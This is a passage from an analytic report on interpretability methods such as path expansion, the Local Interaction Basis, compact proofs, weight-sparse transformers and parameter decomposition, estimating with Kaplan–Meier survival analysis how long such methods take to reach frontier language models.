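The 1 stands for passing the stream on unchanged, a for the heads in the first layer and b for those in the second. Each term on the right represents a kind of path. The first goes straight from the current token to the prediction, and can encode, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The last goes through a head in each layer. The equation holds only if the attention patterns stay fixed, so researchers treat them as constants and explain them separately.

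In a one-layer model, this method reduces each attention head to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. The largest entries show what the head does. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens.

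The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The first table can link "in" and "at" to "keep", and the second can link "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither can link the preposition to the ending. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

The method is unwieldy even in small models. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where nothing is mysterious but nobody can hold it all in mind. The number of paths also grows quickly with depth, from 169 in a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer to about 23 trillion in a 12-layer one. Researchers can measure the combined effect of all paths of a given length without listing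 them. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads mattered little, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that they would matter more in larger models.

MLP blocks are a more basic problem because a neuron's output is not a sum over paths. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If one path contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the paths separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The expansion therefore can't continue through these blocks. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues expected to understand only a small portion of a large language model this way.

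Some of the work carried over to larger models. The two-layer model contained induction heads, and Elhage and colleagues reported that large models form many of them in much the same way. But finding induction heads in a large model is different from expanding that model into paths.

Anthropic's attribution graphs come closer, since they also hold attention patterns fixed and add up effects along paths, using transcoder-like features in place of the MLP blocks. If they count as a successor, path expansion arrived with Claude 3.5 Haiku after 39 months. But the graphs already count as the arrival of transcoders, so, as with ACDC, it seems better to record that path expansion did not arrive and that a later method absorbed part of it.

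### The Local Interaction Basis

SAEs assume that a network has more features than dimensions. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a simpler possibility: that a network has no more features than dimensions, but that its features don't line up with single neurons. If so, choosing new axes for the activations should be enough to reveal the features. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, proposed a way to choose these axes (LIB for short):

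1. In each layer, find the directions along which the activations vary, drop those that barely vary, and rescale the rest so that they all vary equally.
2. Starting near the output and working backwards, measure how strongly each direction affects the features already found in the next layer.
3. Turn the axes to line up with the strongest effects, and drop any direction that has almost no effect.
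4. Draw a graph of how strongly the features in each layer affect those in the next, and look for clusters that might be separate circuits.

The first step alone is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that served as the baseline. To see what the later steps add, suppose a layer has two neurons and the next layer uses only their sum. If the difference between the neurons varies a lot, PCA treats it as important, but LIB drops it because nothing later depends on it.

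LIB worked fairly well on toy tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Across the five models, PCA kept about 14 features in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the answer, while LIB kept three. But LIB's features were no easier to interpret.

It did better on small image classifiers, where it found a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. To check this interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along that direction to its average for each image's correct category, animal or vehicle. The classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the classifier used the direction to tell the two categories apart.

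On GPT-2 Small, the first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found these too. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but this did not explain the texts on which it was moderately active. With either LIB or PCA, researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections between features before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB had only a slight, noisy advantage. The graph of these connections did not separate into modules.

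A lack of computing power does not explain these results, since the main step took about 24 GPU-hours on GPT-2 Small. LIB gave sparser connections on a much smaller language model, for which Bushnaq and colleagues had used more data, so more data might have helped on GPT-2 Small too. But they judged that even a similar improvement there would not have been good enough for their purposes, and they suspected that their starting assumption was wrong for language models. LIB can find at most 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, because the stream holds 768 numbers for each token. If the model stores thousands of features in superposition, no choice of 768 axes can separate them all.

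Four of LIB's developers were among the five who introduced parameter decomposition eight months later. Parameter decomposition doesn't have the limit they had blamed for LIB's problems. It addresses the same task as LIB but doesn't use LIB's main idea, so the two should probably count as separate lines of methods. Counting them as one line would reduce the number of non-arrivals by one and date parameter decomposition from May 2024 instead of January 2025.

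### Compact proofs of model performance

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a model works to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. Without an explanation, researchers can get a tight guarantee only by running the model on every input, which is impossible for a language model. With one, they may be able to prove that checking far fewer cases is enough.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 151 one-layer transformers with no MLP blocks, a single attention head and about 8,000 weights each. The task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all worked in roughly the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. It then copies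 what it attends to.

Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy. The next proof checks only certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, because a model of this kind that is right on those must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from the same numbers. The proofs that need the least computation use the explanation of the attention head to treat many small numbers as a group, so they don't have to check every set of three. They assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

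| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Cheaper approximations for the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

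The first step down is well worth taking, because it saves a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy that the proofs guarantee by less than five percentage points. Saving a further factor of about 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The models themselves are no less accurate in the lower rows.

The trick in the fourth row shows why. Suppose two parts of a model depend on the same number y, which is either 1 or −1. The first part contributes y and the second −y, so together they always contribute 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −1 for each part, or −2 in total, which can never happen. Grouping everything that depends on y before taking the worst case gives the correct answer, 0. But researchers can do this only if they know which parts vary together.

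The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of it. Replacing the table with this pattern therefore causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately, without ever multiplying them out, would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee is worthless.

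This would presumably get worse with depth. If four factors are each up to 10% too large, their product can be up to 46% too large. With 40 such factors, it can be about 45 times the true value. In practice, errors of random sign would largely cancel, but a proof can't assume this without justification. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, but that would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

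Proof is a safer test of explanations than causal scrubbing, which some false explanations pass. A poor explanation makes the guarantee weak but never false. The guarantees tended to be higher for models whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely, so they seem to measure faithfulness.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess explanations that researchers found by other means, and lists two later papers that use it. No one seems to have applied it to a frontier model. Gross and colleagues leave larger models with MLP blocks to future work, and acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the models they studied.

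### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI instead tried to train a language model that is easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

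The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the model outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

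Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. For example, one model uses a nine-connection circuit to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This explanation predicts that a very long list will dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment will also cause an error. Both happened, and the long-list failure also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. These predictions test the explanation better than a high score on the original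 task does, because they concern mistakes that nobody had yet observed.

Even so, Gao and colleagues took about a day to work out by hand each of the three circuits they studied, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. Circuits for more complex tasks still included neurons with several functions. The researchers also thought that full confidence in the circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing, because replacing parts with their averages is an imperfect test.

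A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They concluded that it would be infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way or to fully explain an existing one.

They proposed two less ambitious goals. One is to train a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. These might reveal kinds of circuits that researchers could then look for in frontier models. The other is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", which translate activations between them before each attention or MLP block. Researchers could then train the sparse model only on a narrow but important topic, such as deception.

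Gao and colleagues first tested bridges on an ordinary model with four layers. They changed the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to translate the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

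The method would probably never reach frontier models if that required a frontier developer to train its main model with sparse weights. But using a bridge to connect a sparse model to a frontier model on one topic would count as applying the method to that frontier model, and the method's developers consider this worth attempting. Anyone recording the method should specify which of the two they are waiting for.

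Work in 2026 has stayed with small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have recognisable functions, using a sparse model for code, a pair of models trained on simple stories and an ordinary model with 70 million weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had recognisable functions, a far larger share than in the ordinary models. A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives the same limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has passed the limit, since the survey may only be repeating the original paper's figure.

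A related project shows why the stated aim matters when choosing cases. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, activates only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block at a time. These neurons are mostly easy to interpret, so the model provides a reference for checking other methods. The directions recovered by SAEs had an average similarity of 0.47 to the directions the neurons actually write to the residual stream, compared with 0.71 for transcoders, where 1 is a perfect match.

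This model's main purpose is to test methods for use elsewhere, so it is useful at its present size and should not count as a non-arrival. Korznikov and colleagues think their results point towards larger interpretable models, which makes it a borderline case, but the rules exclude it for now.

### Unpublished failures and private use

No list can include methods that researchers tried and never published. LIB's developers, unusually, wrote up a negative result, but they had already tried earlier versions on modular addition, handwritten digits and GPT-2 Small. Most teams whose method fails on its first language model probably have less reason to write a paper.

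Someone whose published method already works on GPT-2 Small can ignore the ideas that failed before reaching that stage. But a funder choosing among untested ideas needs to count those failures, and should expect a lower success rate than any published list suggests.

The count also omits private work inside AI companies, which can bias it in either direction. Elhage and colleagues presented work only on small models, but they mention that experiments on large ones informed their framework. Anthropic already had software for inspecting the activations of large models, and an internal website where staff could edit a text and see how the activations changed. Its staff may have used parts of path expansion on those models without publishing the results. Such private use can make the recorded date of a method's arrival at frontier models too late, as it probably did for probes, or leave that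 arrival unrecorded.

A company may also have tried a published method on its best model, learned nothing useful and not reported it. Outsiders would think that nobody had tried the method at that scale, and might spend months repeating the attempt. Researchers could be asked which methods they abandoned and how far they got, which would recover some of this history. For work on unreleased models, the companies would have to agree to answer.

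## Deciding whether a young method has stalled

Parameter decomposition had not reached a frontier model by November 2026, 22 months after *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. It may have stalled or may just be young. A forecaster can use its age to roughly estimate the chance that it will still reach a frontier model, then adjust that estimate using evidence of how the work is going.

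### What a method's age implies

Parameter decomposition has gone 22 months without reaching a frontier model, which is not unusually long. Of the seven methods known to have reached one, four took longer: steering vectors, SAEs, influence functions and probes. Causal scrubbing is unusually late at roughly 48 months. Only influence functions and probes took longer than that, and the figure for probes is an upper limit.

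This comparison leaves out methods that never reach frontier models. Suppose half of all methods eventually arrive, and their lags follow an exponential distribution with a median of 20 months, close to the middle of the recorded lags. If 100 methods are published on the same day, then after 22 months about 23 of the 50 that will eventually arrive (47%) have not yet done so, along with the 50 that never will. A method that has not arrived by then therefore has a chance of 23 in 73, or about 0.32, of eventually arriving.

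In general, let p be the share of methods that ever arrive, and let S(t) be the share of those methods that take longer than t (the mixture model's S_u). Then

chance of still arriving after waiting t = p × S(t) / (p × S(t) + 1 − p)

The same assumptions give about 0.16 for causal scrubbing at 48 months. Truncation makes recorded lags too short, so the table also shows results for an exponential distribution with a mean of four years.

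| Share that ever arrive (p) | Parameter decomposition, median 20 months | Parameter decomposition, mean 4 years | Causal scrubbing, median 20 months | Causal scrubbing, mean 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The choice of p matters far more than the choice of curve. Waiting 22 months multiplies the odds of arrival by 0.47 or 0.63, depending on the curve, while raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies them by 16. Nobody has a good estimate of p for interpretability. If it were 5%, the share of promising medical discoveries that had a licence after about two decades, parameter decomposition's chance of arriving would be 2 or 3%.

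Waiting for arrivals is also a slow way to tell whether a method has stalled, so a forecaster who wants to know sooner needs other evidence. With p at 0.5, parameter decomposition has a 9 to 11% chance of arriving in the next 12 months. If it doesn't, its chance of ever arriving falls from 0.32 to 0.24 with the shorter lags, or from 0.39 to 0.33 with the longer ones.

### Evidence that age leaves out

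The most direct evidence of whether a young method has stalled is whether researchers are still applying it to larger models than before. Results for single matrices have to be compared separately from results for whole models.

A record that has stopped growing can also mislead, because methods sometimes move suddenly to much larger models. Two and a half years after the work on BERT, Anthropic was still demonstrating SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, and seven months later it had results from Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, wrote that much of the earlier interpretability research had used models like GPT-2, which were too small for real applications. Someone who judged SAEs by model size alone in the summer of 2023 could easily have concluded that they had stalled.

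It would have helped to check whether people were still working on the problem, as Anthropic and others were. But a count of papers measures effort, and researchers can keep publishing about a method that has stalled.

A method has probably stalled if its developers named a barrier and left because of it, and nobody replaced them. If they are working on the barrier, that is ordinary research.

Finally, another method may have taken over the task, as happened to ACDC, in which case the original method is better described as "replaced" than "stalled". Causal scrubbing has stalled, because the largest model it has been applied to is still GPT-2 Small, its developers have moved on, and nobody has solved the problems they described.

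### How influence functions would have scored

Influence functions show how judging a method early can lead to the wrong conclusion. In June 2020, 39 months after their first use in deep learning, researchers reported that their estimates were often wrong in deep networks. With p at 0.5, the formula would have given influence functions a 21% chance of arriving with the shorter lags and 31% with the longer ones. By May 2023, after 74 months, those chances would have fallen to 7% and 18%, respectively. Three months later, influence functions worked on a model with 52 billion weights, just below the frontier.

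The success of influence functions doesn't refute the formula, since something with a 7% chance happens about one time in 14. Influence functions make a good example only because they succeeded, and methods that went just as long without success and never reached frontier models are easier to forget.

The method seemed to have stalled because critics had found a real fault in it and the largest model it had been used on was still small. It would have helped to notice that people were still publishing on it, and to look for versions that claimed less than the original, since one of these eventually scaled. A forecaster watching parameter decomposition should likewise look for weaker versions that scale, as well as larger runs of the strict one.

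### The largest models decomposed so far

Under the strict version, the whole-model record is the 67-million-weight transformer that researchers decomposed with VPD in April 2026. That figure includes the token tables, which VPD left out. Without them, the model has 28 million weights, according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026).

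Looser versions of the method have been applied at larger scale. ASPD has split every attention and MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small, about 85 million weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, 2026) describes a related method that can replace all of a model's attention and MLP matrices at once. This method first trains the replacement's nonzero values further, so the result may no longer match the original weights closely.

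Vigouroux and Sharkey tried to reach larger models by decomposing only what a model needs for certain texts. Their method trains on two streams of text. On the target texts, the model must work with a few rank-one parts while an adversary removes some or all of the rest. On ordinary text, a catch-all part that holds the remaining weights always stays on. Without the ordinary text, the parts could have arbitrary effects on text outside the target.

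They first used the model from the VPD study and targeted CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts instead of 9,972. A model built from those parts alone predicted CSS much as the original did, but failed on every other language they tried. On English text, it tended to predict "the" over and over.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small and chose two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They found two pairs of parts that seemed to hold these associations and swapped what the two parts in each pair write. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

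That is good evidence that the parts do what they seem to do, but it covers only two short memorised phrases. The targeted decomposition also isn't a piece of a full one. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 parts for the same two prompts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708. One reason is that a narrow target lets the method merge parts that always act together on that target.

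### Who is still working on it

Work on parameter decomposition has increased. New papers on it or a closely related method appeared each month from July to September 2026, and the ASPD paper came from a university group outside the original team.

The project also might have ended when Apollo Research, where it began, decided to concentrate on testing models for dangerous behaviour, but the original team kept it going. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey said that he, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq had moved to Goodfire to continue the work. The interviewer mentioned that Goodfire had raised $50 million, and Sharkey agreed that private money could make a big difference to scaling. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking showed that it can also handle large models.

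At least one researcher from the first paper has also worked on a different approach. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which studies models trained from the start to be easier to understand.

### Barriers and rivals

The developers have removed some of the barriers they named. SPD fixed most of APD's memory problem within five months. How to group rank-one parts into whole mechanisms was still an open question at the time of the 2025 interview, but the VPD paper later included a first method for doing so.

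Besides the open question of how much adversarial resistance is enough, the method faces other barriers. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to reach frontier models, with no known right answer to guide the engineering.

They also describe how the method can miss backup mechanisms. Because it rewards using as few parts as possible, it may keep only one of two mechanisms that do the same job. To test this, they trained a toy transformer in which either of two attention blocks could do the task alone, and the decomposition missed many of the attention parts. They found preliminary signs of the same fault in the CSS experiment. No version of parameter decomposition has solved this problem yet, which matters because someone trying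 to erase a dangerous fact from a model would need to find every copy of it.

No other method has clearly taken over the task, but a possible rival appeared in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers thought. If so, researchers might be able to use the network's own neurons as the parts and would have less need to search for better ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate, based on a random sample of 500, that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, is roughly 90%, but Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

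Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that partial explanations of neurons will add up to a complete picture. Explaining neurons also leaves out the attention blocks, which VPD can decompose. Still, if Cammarata's approach works on large models, Goodfire may move staff to it from parameter decomposition.

### Ready to scale, or still far too small

When VPD's developers announced it in May 2026, they wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. They had some grounds for saying this, because in 15 months they had gone from toy models to a whole language model, fixing serious faults along the way, and they had money, staff and access to large open models. "Models people care about" could also mean useful open models with a few billion weights, which would be a much easier goal than frontier models.

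One reason to doubt their claim is that the record is 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They are more cautious in their paper than in the announcement, since they expect larger models to reveal unforeseen problems and accept that key parts of the method may need rethinking. Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey, who also co-wrote the VPD paper, called scaling the method to large models "a costly and risky endeavor". In the ASPD study, VPD also scored at or near chance on the two larger models, although its developers might have tuned it better.

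Goodfire made a similar claim about SPD in June 2025, when it announced that the method removed key barriers to scaling. But in its 2026 account of VPD, Goodfire acknowledged that nobody had yet applied SPD to a full language model. The team managed that only after adding adversarial ablation. SPD was a step towards larger models but was not ready for them, and the claim about VPD may well turn out to be only partly right too.

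On balance, parameter decomposition is young and has not stalled. Its record on whole models is seven months old, people inside and outside the original team are still extending the method, and its developers are working on the barriers they have named. This evidence supports a somewhat higher chance that the method will eventually reach frontier models than its age alone would suggest. It doesn't support a plan that needs the method to work on a frontier model within a year or two.

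### What would count as stalling

Without a deadline, "young" could excuse any delay. It would be fair to call parameter decomposition stalled if, by the end of April 2028, nobody has published a decomposition that

- covers every attention and MLP matrix of a language model with at least one billion weights, and
- resists adversarial ablation at least as well as VPD did on its small model, where the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search.

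That allows two years from the VPD paper for the record to grow by a factor of 15, or slightly less than fourfold a year. At that rate, it would not reach one trillion weights until 2033, and frontier models may be larger than that by then. At tenfold a year, it would reach one trillion in mid-2030, 65 months after APD, which would be a shorter lag than for influence functions.

The second condition matters because a method can reach larger models by dropping its hardest requirement. ASPD could still qualify if it passed the adversarial test, but decomposing a single matrix of a larger model would not be enough. A targeted decomposition of a frontier model would settle the question early because it would count as an arrival at the level of a run.

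In April 2028, parameter decomposition will be 39 months old, the same age as influence functions were when researchers called them fragile. A forecaster who calls it stalled then should lower their estimate of its chances of reaching a frontier model, but not to zero. More papers on small models should not postpone that judgment, but it could come sooner if Goodfire's team gave up on the method, as Redwood did with causal scrubbing, and nobody else took it on.

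## Recomputing the delay with every method counted

The median lag of the seven methods known to have reached frontier models is 24 months. Including seven published methods that have not reached them raises the median to 77 months, although this figure depends heavily on two old methods. The tables and results below are this report's own calculations, not published findings.

### Fourteen methods and their dates

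The delay for each method runs from its first demonstration on a neural network to its first recorded use on a frontier model, at any level. The table counts some borderline models as frontier models. For influence functions, it uses the 52-billion-weight model, which was just below the frontier, and for transcoders it uses Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a small commercial model. The delay for SAEs starts with the work on BERT. Attribution graphs already count as the first frontier use of transcoders, so the table doesn't also count them as a use of ACDC or path expansion.

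| Method | Start | Arrival | Lag in months | Age in months on 5 December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | February 2026 | 2 | 12 | arrived |
| Logit diff amplification | 2025 | September 2025 | 8 at most | 15 to 23 | arrived |
| Transcoders | June 2024 | March 2025 | 9 | 30 | arrived |
| Weight-sparse transformers | November 2025 | none | over 13 | 13 | young |
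| Parameter decomposition | January 2025 | none | over 23 | 23 | young |
| Steering vectors | May 2022 | May 2024 | 24 | 55 | arrived |
| Compact proofs | June 2024 | none | over 30 | 30 | unclear |
| Local Interaction Basis | May 2024 | none | over 31 | 31 | dropped by its developers |
| SAEs | March 2021 | May 2024 | 38 | 69 | arrived |
| ACDC | April 2023 | none | over 44 | 44 | replaced |
| Causal scrubbing | December 2022 | none | over 48 | 48 | stalled |
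| Path expansion | December 2021 | none | over 60 | 60 | partly absorbed by a later method |
| Influence functions | March 2017 | August 2023 | 77 | 117 | arrived |
| Probes | October 2016 | September 2025 | 107 at most | 122 | arrived |

The table gives every arrival the same weight, however complete it was. The SAE date comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining features were enough to count as an arrival, but not enough for a planner who needs a full map of a model.

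### The Kaplan–Meier estimate, step by step

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still well. They usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, as *Survival Analysis Part I* describes:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all arrival times up to t

Here S(t) is the share of methods that have not yet arrived at a frontier model t months after publication. Just before each arrival time, n methods are under observation and have not yet arrived, and d of them arrive at that time. Each factor is the share of those n methods that do not arrive at that time.

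A method that has not arrived counts in n only up to its present age. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, count for every arrival time up to 13 months and then drop out. The curve falls only when a method arrives, so dropping out does not lower it.

All 14 methods are under observation at the start. Three arrive within nine months, which leaves 11. Weight-sparse transformers and parameter decomposition then drop out at 13 and 23 months, so nine remain when steering vectors arrive at 24 months. That arrival multiplies the curve by 8/9.

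| Months since publication | Arrival | Waiting just before (n) | Factor | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Activation oracles | 14 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 8 | Logit diff amplification | 13 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 9 | Transcoders | 12 | 11/12 | 79% |
| 24 | Steering vectors | 9 | 8/9 | 70% |
| 38 | SAEs | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 77 | Influence functions | 2 | 1/2 | 29% |
| 107 | Probes | 1 | 0 | 0% |

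At 24 months, the median delay among methods that arrived, only 30% of all methods have arrived. The curve, which shows the share yet to arrive, is still at 58% after five years. The median is 77 months, when the curve first falls below one half, but only two methods were left by then, so a single arrival halved the curve. The final fall to zero doesn't mean every method eventually arrives, because the curve always ends at zero when the case with the longest time is an arrival.

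Some of the uncertain dates make no difference, because the estimator uses only the order of the arrivals relative to the ages of the non-arrivals. The median would be the same if logit diff amplification had taken three months instead of eight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces probing back to studies from 2015, but an earlier start would only lengthen what is already the longest lag.

The estimate would change more if probes had reached a frontier model earlier. If someone at an AI company privately probed one in December 2020, the lag for probes would be 50 months. Three methods were still under observation at 50 months, so the curve would fall by a third, to 39%, and the median would be 50 months instead of 77.

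### Results under other choices

The next table repeats the calculation with one or two changes at a time.

| Choice | Median, arrivals only | Median, all methods | Arrived within 3 years | Arrived within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 24 | 77 | 30% | 42% |
| Arrival means use in a release assessment | 30 | 107 | 22% | 50% |
| Influence functions counted as a non-arrival | 16.5 | 107 | 30% | 42% |
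| ACDC counted as arrived, through attribution graphs | 23.5 | 38 | 38% | 51% |
| ACDC and path expansion both counted that way | 24 | 38 | 38% | 63% |
| Parameter decomposition left out | 24 | 77 | 32% | 43% |
| SAEs dated from the first full papers of 2023 | 9 | 77 | 38% | 38% |
| Only methods first published since 2021 | 9 | 38 | 36% | 52% |
| Influence functions a non-arrival, probes left out | 9 | none | 33% | 46% |

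Of the choices about a single method, crediting ACDC with attribution graphs changes the median most, from 77 months to 38. The case for crediting path expansion with the graphs is at least as strong, so consistency would require crediting both. That would raise the five-year share to 63%, but it would also count one success three times.

Counting ACDC's closer successors, such as edge attribution patching, as versions of ACDC would not change the estimated delay, because none of them is known to have reached a frontier model.

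Leaving out parameter decomposition hardly changes the estimate. It drops out at 23 months, one month before steering vectors arrive, so it affects only the first three steps.

Dating SAEs from 2023 shortens their lag to seven months and cuts the arrivals-only median from 24 months to 9. The median for all methods stays at 77 months, because the curve still doesn't fall below one half until influence functions arrive.

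The release dates for the stricter level of arrival are more certain than they first seemed. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its evaluation tools include some from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time", so it is unlikely to have used SAEs for an earlier card, even in a smaller way. Influence functions have no recorded use in a release assessment, so they count as not having arrived after 117 months.

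The stricter level also raises the share arriving within five years from 42% to 50%, which is absurd because a harder test can't make arrivals more common. The share rises because SAEs now arrive at 54 months, when four methods are under observation, instead of at 38 months, when there were six. Their arrival therefore lowers the curve by a quarter instead of a sixth. With so few methods, a difference of eight percentage points may mean nothing.

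The last row combines two defensible choices about the oldest methods. It does not count influence functions as arrivals, because their model was below the frontier, and it omits probes, because their date is so unreliable. The curve then stops at 54%, so it never reaches the 50% needed for a median.

Adding a fifteenth method probably wouldn't settle the matter. Activation patching is a good candidate, since Lieberum and colleagues used it in July 2023 on Chinchilla, a model just below the frontier. Its start is harder to date, but Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an early version of causal abstraction analysis, a closely related technique, from 2020. A start in 2020 gives a lag of 31 to 42 months. Counting activation patching as an arrival raises the five-year share to about 48% and leaves the median at 77 months.

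### Where the data break the assumptions

The estimator assumes that a method that drops out of observation has the same prospects of reaching a frontier model as methods of the same age that remain. That is reasonable for parameter decomposition, which drops out only because it is young. It is less reasonable for causal scrubbing, whose developers have stopped working on it, or for ACDC, which few people have a reason to scale.

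A simple alternative is to assume that the methods people have dropped or replaced will never arrive. The Local Interaction Basis, ACDC, causal scrubbing and path expansion then stay in n permanently. The five-year share barely changes, at 40%, but the later part of the curve does change. It falls to 49.9% at 77 months, just under half, so the median stays at 77 months, and it levels off at 40%. If compact proofs never arrive either, the median moves to 107 months and the curve levels off at 44%.

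Either version is more believable than a curve that falls to zero, but the data can't show which is right, because the plateau comes from deciding beforehand which methods will never arrive. *No cure for cure models*, a paper on the medical version of this problem, warns that the end of the curve is the hardest part to estimate because few cases may remain there. It calls using that part of the curve to draw conclusions about the indefinite future "wishful thinking". In the main calculation, the curve after five years depends on two methods.

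Probes and influence functions are the only methods in the table from before 2021, and they are there because they reached frontier models. Other methods from those years may well have stayed on small networks, but nobody has listed them. This selection affects the early part of the curve as well as the end. Both methods waited at least 77 months, so they increase n at every earlier step but could not have arrived then, which makes early arrivals look rarer. Without them, the share arriving within five years rises from 42% to 52%.

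Recent methods probably push the estimate the other way. Logit diff amplification and activation oracles were noticed because they appeared in Anthropic's system cards, but other methods published in 2025 may have been left off the list because they never reached a frontier model. Adding ten such methods would lower the five-year share from 42% to 35%. The list also omits methods whose first use on a frontier model is hard to date. One of these translates a model's intermediate activations into predicted tokens, and Cao and colleagues trace it to 2020.

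Multiplying the factors assumes that the arrivals are independent, but they are not. All seven recorded arrivals are on Anthropic's models. SAEs and steering with SAE features arrived in the same paper, and probes and logit diff amplification in the same system card. Templeton and colleagues describe scaling SAEs as a major priority for their team in the preceding eight months, so that arrival partly reflects one group's decision about what to work on. The non-arrivals overlap too. Several people worked on both the Local Interaction Basis and parameter decomposition, and Redwood Research contributed to both causal scrubbing and ACDC. The 14 rows therefore contain less information than 14 independent histories would.

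### How wide the uncertainty is

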